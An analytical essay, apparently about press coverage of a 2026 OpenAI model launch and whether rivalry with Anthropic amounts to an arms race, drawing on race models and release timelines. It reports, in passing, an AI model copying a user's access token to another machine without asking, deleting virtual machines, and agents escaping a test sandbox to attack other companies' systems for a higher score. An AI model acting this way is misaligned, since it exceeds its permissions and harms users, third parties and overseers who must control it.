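Roytburg and Nolan, whose headline was about Trump-approved customers, reported the unfavourable result most plainly, writing that Sol "appears to lag slightly behind Mythos 5". The Decoder reported the result in a picture caption. Its introduction describes Sol as going "toe to toe" with Claude Mythos in cybersecurity, which is fair if the comparison is with Mythos Preview but generous if it is with Mythos 5. The Decoder also noted that Mythos had managed complete attacks in a different test, while Sol had not produced a complete attack against a browser.

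Much of the confusion comes from Anthropic using the name "Mythos" for two models in three months. A reader who sees that Sol beat Mythos 5 at coding and matched Mythos Preview at hacking could easily think the two Mythos models were one, and that Sol had caught up with it on everything. Deutscher explained that Mythos Preview was the earlier model, but she gave OpenAI's comparison with it and no figure for Mythos 5, so her readers couldn't tell that Mythos 5, the model in her headline, had the better score.

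Deutscher's wording was otherwise fairly careful. She attributed the coding claim to OpenAI and limited it to "certain coding tasks", although one benchmark is weak evidence even for that. She also understated Sol's performance on the genomics test, writing that it matched OpenAI's previous flagship with fewer tokens. OpenAI reported better results as well, and The Decoder gives the best scores as 30% for Sol and 22% for the earlier model.

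Xinzhiyuan made the strongest claim, writing that Sol had pulled Mythos 5 off the throne overnight after only 17 days at number one. The dates are right, but the ranking is based on a single benchmark. Xinzhiyuan led with Sol Ultra's 91.9%, which comes from several agents working together, and then argued that Sol's 88.8% alone was enough to beat Anthropic's two flagships. Sol did score higher, but its lead over Mythos 5 is less than one task out of 89. Anthropic had also switched Mythos 5 off for all customers for about 14 of the 17 days.

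Xinzhiyuan saw this as part of a trend. It wrote that GPT-5.5 had held first place for less than a month before Mythos 5 took it, and concluded that models were holding first place for less and less time. Two intervals can't establish that, and a company can shorten an interval by choosing which benchmark to announce.

The same article was surprisingly frank about Sol's faults, which is presumably where ifeng got its headline. Xinzhiyuan mentioned the three virtual machines that Sol deleted by mistake. It also described a case from OpenAI's system card in which Sol couldn't read a file during a remote job. To get the job running, Sol copied an access token from the local computer to another machine without asking the user. But Xinzhiyuan overstated METR's response when it wrote that METR gave up on producing a score. METR published three estimates of Sol's time horizon and warned that none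 was robust.

Mythos 5 did best on SWE-Bench Pro, but its large lead there became visible only on 9 July, so reporters can't be blamed for missing it. On 26 June, the main evidence against a clear win for GPT-5.6 Sol was the ExploitBench chart.

### What invited the race frame

The press was already describing a race between OpenAI and Anthropic before Sol existed. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, to selected users. Bloomberg Law's headline was *OpenAI Releases Cyber Model to Limited Group in Race With Mythos* (2026). OpenAI was limiting access then too, but by its own choice, so there was no dispute with Washington that could have replaced the rivalry in the headline.

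Both companies also publish charts and claims that rank their models against other companies' models. A reporter on a deadline can easily turn a chart showing a new model just ahead of a rival's into a headline about which company is winning. Calling a model the "new state of the art" likewise means that it has overtaken another. On 9 June, Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, so reporters would naturally ask whether the next big model was stronger.

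The companies' plans to go public may also have encouraged the "arms race" coverage. Both had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, according to Reuters. Investors choosing between them would want to know which was ahead, and Benzinga writes for investors. But Reuters put the filings at the bottom of a story about the government.

OpenAI, however, devoted far more of its post to safeguards than to capabilities. Most reports that went into any detail mentioned some of those safeguards, but none of the 20 headlines did. A company's account of its own precautions is hard to check and rarely surprising, so editors had little reason to put it in a headline.

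Some writers needed little prompting to describe the launch as a fight. Primetel, a Cypriot telecoms company, published *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol to counter the Claude Mythos threat* during the preview. The piece, which wasn't part of the sample, ends with OpenAI refusing to "surrender its crown" in a battle against Claude. In Xinzhiyuan's version, Anthropic had the crown and OpenAI took it. The two accounts have the same plot with the champion and the challenger swapped, which suggests that the writers started with the plot and fitted the companies to it.

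### The coverage in July

When Sol became available to the public on 9 July, the government still appeared in many of the stories but was less prominent than before. Three of eight reports from around that date led with the government. Stan (2026) called Sol the first American frontier model cleared through a government access process in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*. Smillie (2026) led with the negotiations in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, and Quartz (2026) opened with the administration's approval before turning to efficiency.

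The other five headlines led with the product or the company. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, alluded to the government only as the cause of a delay. OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches its new family of models with GPT-5.6* placed the models in an "increasingly crowded field". The other three reports were two from Axios and one from Platformer. Three of the eight headlines led with the government, a smaller share than 14 out of 20, but with numbers this small a drop of that size would happen by chance about one time in eight.

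Axios changed its emphasis between June and July. On 26 June it explained the launch's importance by saying that Washington was starting to treat the most advanced models as products needing review. On 9 July it began the equivalent sentence with the leading companies "speeding forward at breakneck speed" and put the administration's second thoughts after that. A day earlier, it had predicted that the public rollout would "intensify competition among the leading AI developers", and mentioned that Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 was also on its way. None of the eight headlines contains the word "race", but the July coverage implied one more strongly than most of the June reports had. The Next Web's coverage hardly changed. Its story in June was that the government had approved the customers, and in July that it had approved the release.

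In June reporters had compared Sol with Mythos 5, which very few readers would ever use, but in July they compared it with Fable 5, which Anthropic had just restored to the public. The comparisons also came increasingly from people who had tried both models. These changes made the coverage more like product reviews. Axios reported that Pietro Schirano, who runs MagicPath AI, had told his followers on X that Sol was the best model he had ever used, but that Shumer preferred Fable. Platformer quoted Dylan Field, the chief executive of the design company Figma, who called the two models "apples and oranges" and thought it a mistake to compare them at all.

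OpenAI compared its model with Anthropic's much more openly in July than in June. Its July announcement began with Sol's lead over Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, while the text of its June announcement had named no current Anthropic model. Platformer reported that result and Sol's lead on a coding index, and noted that OpenAI had chosen to mention these benchmarks. But Platformer didn't mention SWE-Bench Pro, where the same announcement put Sol about 15 points behind Fable 5.

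The press also covered cost. Altman told CNBC that Sol was 54% more token-efficient at agentic coding. Quartz reported the figure along with his claim that this put Sol level with or ahead of rival models. OODA Loop gave the same figure after reporting that Altman had promised models "orders of magnitude more efficient and cost-effective". One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, but even on the most generous reading of the 54% figure, Sol used only a little under half as many tokens as before.

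## Whether the launch escalated a race

Benzinga used the term "arms race" in its headline. Scholars of international relations use the term in a fairly specific sense, which doesn't obviously cover two companies selling software.

### What counts as an arms race

In 1979 Michael Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more nations. The growth must come from their rivalry rather than from separate domestic causes. The nations must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. According to Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Wallace put the normal growth of military spending at 4 to 5% a year, and its growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes 20 to 25%. The naval competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a classic case.

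Scharre argued that military AI failed this test on spending. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Private investment was much larger, but most of it didn't go into weapons, so counting it would make the word "arms" even less accurate. He also objected that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile.

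Commercial competition differs from an arms race in its aims and often in its results. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that the leading AI companies seek profit, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. Both sides in an arms race can spend enormous sums and end up no safer, whereas competition between companies can benefit customers even if neither company pulls ahead. For example, by September Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 5.5, which beat Fable 5.1 on most benchmarks, at 40% of Fable 5.1's price (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*).

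In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) were more concerned with the effects of calling AI a race. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as research groups competing for scarce talent and China announcing ambitions to lead, but worried that it could undermine cooperation on developing AI responsibly. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar warning from contributors to a collection of Cambridge essays, who think the framing can become self-fulfilling whether or not it is accurate.

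The framing also helps people who want less regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians routinely invoke a race with China to argue for light rules at home. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the same argument in technology companies' newspaper advertisements, white papers and testimony to Congress.

Most of this criticism is about the United States and China, and it does not rule out a race between companies. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the race between the two countries largely a fiction, but adds that there is a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), mainly among American companies. AGI is AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as the most capable people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubted that any such race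 had begun, but noted that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, both want democratic countries to reach AGI first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (October 2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, found that China did not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and warned the United States against provoking it to start.

There are two good replies to Scharre's objection. First, he describes a looser, biological sense of "arms race", in which predators and prey keep adapting to each other and neither gains a lasting advantage. This sense fits two companies leapfrogging each other quite well. Second, AI has moved closer to being a weapon since he wrote. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model could build working cyberattacks, a kind of risk people don't usually associate with electricity.

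OpenAI and Anthropic are not states with military budgets, so under Wallace's definition Sol's launch could not have escalated an arms race between them. It might have escalated a race in the looser sense, which could also be dangerous. Scharre's main fear was a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which competitors skip tests to get a system out first. His example is the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The Osprey's managers were hurrying to meet a funding deadline, not to beat a rival, so skipped tests alone don't prove that there is a race.

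### Why rivals might take more risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the race to the bottom, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

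A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *es*, so the expected gain is *εes*/*µ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The two balance when

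*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team raises it to 67%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely.

In this model, information makes disaster more likely. If each of the two teams learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. By that reasoning, the benchmark tables that OpenAI and Anthropic publish might be harmful.

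*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about information, because the firms in its model can respond to each other. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and each firm can find it worthwhile to slow down as long as the other does. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder, since a firm that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts. This model seems closer to the situation of OpenAI and Anthropic, which launch models repeatedly and can see each other's launches.

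In the simplest version of the model, both firms do better by advancing only as fast as safety research than by racing if the yearly hazard of disaster exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and *α* − *β* is the rate at which profits grow when both race. If racing made profits grow by 10% a year and safety research moved at half the firms' top speed, the threshold would be a hazard of 5% a year. A shared interest in restraint isn't enough to prevent a race, because each firm would still be tempted to pull ahead alone.

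In the model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. But Gan assumed the racing speed and then set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose it. The result is therefore an estimate of how much rivalry would be needed to explain that speed, not evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic are racing.

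Some experimental evidence suggests that people take risks when a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half, which raised the player's own risk of a setback. Contrary to the preregistered hypotheses, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

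In a later, exploratory analysis, an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would make one next. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. The players risked their own winnings, whereas an AI company's mistakes can hurt everyone.

Wallace's definition and the work on safety suggest three questions to ask about the launches of June 2026:

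- Did one company act because of the other?
- Did the pace of releases quicken?
- Did either company give up caution for speed?

### Whether either company was reacting to the other

OpenAI previewed Sol 17 days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5, but it can't have built Sol in that time. Matt Shumer, the investor who reviewed both models, got access to Sol on 27 May, 13 days before Mythos 5 came out. Pietro Schirano, another early tester, wrote just before the public release that he had been using Sol "for months", according to Axios.

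There were public signs as well. Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 appeared briefly in a Codex log entry in mid-May. By late May, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave an 80 to 89% chance of a public release by 30 June. Codersera is a vendor's blog and weak evidence by itself, but its account fits the testers' dates.

Sol's reported knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, is 16 February 2026, which also suggests an early start. The date doesn't show when OpenAI decided to launch, since a company can spend months testing a model or wait for a good moment to release it.

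Mythos 5 is very unlikely to be the reason OpenAI launched Sol, but it certainly affected how the company presented the model, because OpenAI included Mythos 5 in its charts. It may also have affected the launch date, but this is unknown. Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch for 26 June, but he did not say when the company had chosen that date.

If Anthropic hurried OpenAI, Mythos Preview is a more likely cause than Mythos 5. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 80 days before Sol's preview, and a week after that announcement OpenAI began offering a cybersecurity model to selected users. OpenAI may equally have hurried Anthropic. Rumours about GPT-5.6 were public in May, and Anthropic released Fable 5 three weeks before the date Polymarket traders were betting on. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic moved its launch forward, but the sequence of events fits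 that explanation about as well as it fits OpenAI responding to Mythos 5.

The dates over the following months look more suspicious. OpenAI's flagship followed Anthropic's by 16 days in April, by 17 in June and by about three weeks in September. If OpenAI's releases had fallen at random between Anthropic's, all three would have come within three weeks only about one time in 40. But two companies that each release a flagship every two or three months will keep releasing close together for a while if they happen to start that way, even if neither is responding to the other. The September case is particularly doubtful. Axios reported that OpenAI's next model, Astra, had been rumoured for earlier in the summer, so it may have followed Anthropic's release only because it was late.

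The clearest reactions were about commercial terms and were of a kind common in most industries. Just after Sol went on general sale, Anthropic let subscribers keep Fable 5 for another week, a decision Simon Willison attributed to Sol. In August, OpenAI courted businesses that disliked Anthropic's data-retention rule.

Anthropic's launch probably also led the government to slow OpenAI's release of Sol. Officials had just dealt with a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 when they asked OpenAI to limit its preview.

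### Whether the pace quickened

The table lists each company's most capable new models from April to November 2026. Each date is when outside customers could first use the model, even if only in a restricted programme.

| Company | Release | Date | Days since the company's previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June | 63 |
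| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 64 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 family | About 22 September | About 88 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | By 17 November | About 56 |

Both companies took longer to release their next flagship after June than they had before, whereas an escalation should have shortened the interval. The autumn intervals were shorter, but Anthropic's was still longer than its spring interval, and the date of GPT-6.2 Astra is too uncertain to draw much from OpenAI's.

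The result depends on which models count as flagships. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5 around 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Including them shortens the gaps between its releases from June onwards to 45, 39, 21 and 48 days, so releases appear to speed up in the summer. A fair comparison would also include the Opus models from the spring, when releases were also close together. Opus 4.8 was already on sale when Fable 5 appeared, and Codersera was still comparing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7 on 28 May, so Opus 4.8 may have come out only days before Mythos 5.

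The two companies' launches nearly coincided on 22 September. Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and a price table that Franzen published the same day already listed GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company could have built a model that quickly in response to the other's. One of them might have timed its announcement to draw attention away from the other's, which would be a race for attention more than for capability. The timing might also have been a coincidence, since there were so many releases in the period.

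Franzen thought that AI companies were increasingly competing on how much useful work customers got for each dollar. The prices support this. GPT-6 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. (The two aren't direct equivalents, because OpenAI had moved the flagship role to Astra.)

The intervals are a crude measure. They don't show how much each model improved on the last, and seven months is too short to establish a normal pace. Wallace could compare military budgets with a long historical average, but these companies have no such average.

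Even a clear acceleration in releases might have had a cause other than rivalry. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now wrote most of the leading AI developers' software. If AI tools make it quicker to build the next model, releases will come faster even at a company with no rivals. Wallace excluded growth caused by factors outside the rivalry for much the same reason.

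### Whether caution gave way to speed

Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, so it launched it with a crude biology filter to avoid a longer wait. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a hurried team gives up safety, whereas Anthropic gave up usefulness, because the crude filter blocked more of its customers' questions than a more precise one would have.

OpenAI argued for wider access and disliked the limits on Sol's preview, but it accepted them for 13 days. After the public release, it still restricted the most dangerous security work to verified users. Anthropic had similarly restricted Mythos 5 to selected defenders. In a pure race for customers, neither company would have held back what was arguably its best product.

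The case against the two companies is that both released models with safeguards they knew were imperfect. The UK AI Security Institute had fully broken Sol's safeguards and partly broken Fable 5's, and METR couldn't produce a reliable estimate of Sol's autonomy. A company with no competitor might have fixed the known problems and waited for another round of tests before releasing its model.

It is hard to say how long such a company should have waited, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak. Dropping a planned test to meet a deadline, as happened with the Osprey, would be better evidence of corner-cutting. The published evidence about Sol and Fable 5 shows no dropped tests, though a company would be unlikely to disclose one.

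Anthropic's change of policy between April and June can also be read in two ways. It had at first judged models of this class too dangerous to release, but 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview it sold one to the public. Anthropic says it had built strong enough filters in the meantime. A sceptic would answer that rumours of GPT-5.6 gave it a commercial reason to decide that the filters were good enough. Both could be true. In Anthropic's own tests, the filters performed far better than its earlier ones, so the company didn't simply lower its standards.

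Experts who worry about competition are mostly concerned about something slower and broader than one launch. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which experts could revise their ratings after reading each other's comments, quotes a participant who traced severe harms to pressure to cut corners, deploy and move faster. Even if a company cancelled no tests, such pressure could affect which ones it planned.

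Restricting access to a model is also different from building models more slowly, and neither company is known to have slowed its research in June because of the restrictions on its products. By Fudenberg and Koh's logic, long delays between building and releasing a model could even make restraint harder, because each company would know less about what the other had.

### The calls to slow down

OpenAI did pause some development a few weeks later, after an accident. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. They had attacked the systems of at least two other companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face. Altman said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast,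 "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

OpenAI's pause was real restraint, because Anthropic released Fable 5.1 while OpenAI's Astra was still unavailable. The investor Gavin Baker called that "quite a flex". But the pause followed OpenAI's own security failure, so the company may only have stopped to repair something. It isn't clear how much the pause delayed Astra.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

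Sceptics can point out that the letter asked for little. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown. OpenAI placed that need "at some point in the future". The letter also appeared in a week when AI executives were publishing rival proposals to influence Washington. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists several of them, including one from Amodei on 27 July that combined mandatory safety testing with tighter controls on chips for China. Amodei's proposal would have put some restraints on American companies while making it harder for Chinese ones to catch up.

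Amodei went further in September and called for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the call. The heads of competing companies rarely agree publicly that they are all moving too fast, and they would have little reason to do so if they were trying only to win.

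Critics quoted in the same paper offered the less generous explanation that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Both companies also kept releasing models after September, which isn't necessarily hypocritical. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, because its rivals slow down only partly. A chief executive could therefore sincerely want a common slowdown and still refuse to go first, but outsiders can't tell whether that executive is sincere until somebody proposes a binding rule.

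On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump was meanwhile insisting that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that protects private data on the internet. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in cryptographic methods now in use. They told the US government before the public, withheld the details, and brought forward their own moves to newer encryption standards. A company that cared only about beating its rival could have announced its findings alone and taken the credit.

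The statement is better evidence that the companies cooperated on disclosure than that they slowed development. Neither company promised to delay the models that had found the weaknesses, and the announcement also advertised how capable those models were. The companies had reached very similar results independently, which suggests they were still developing at much the same pace.
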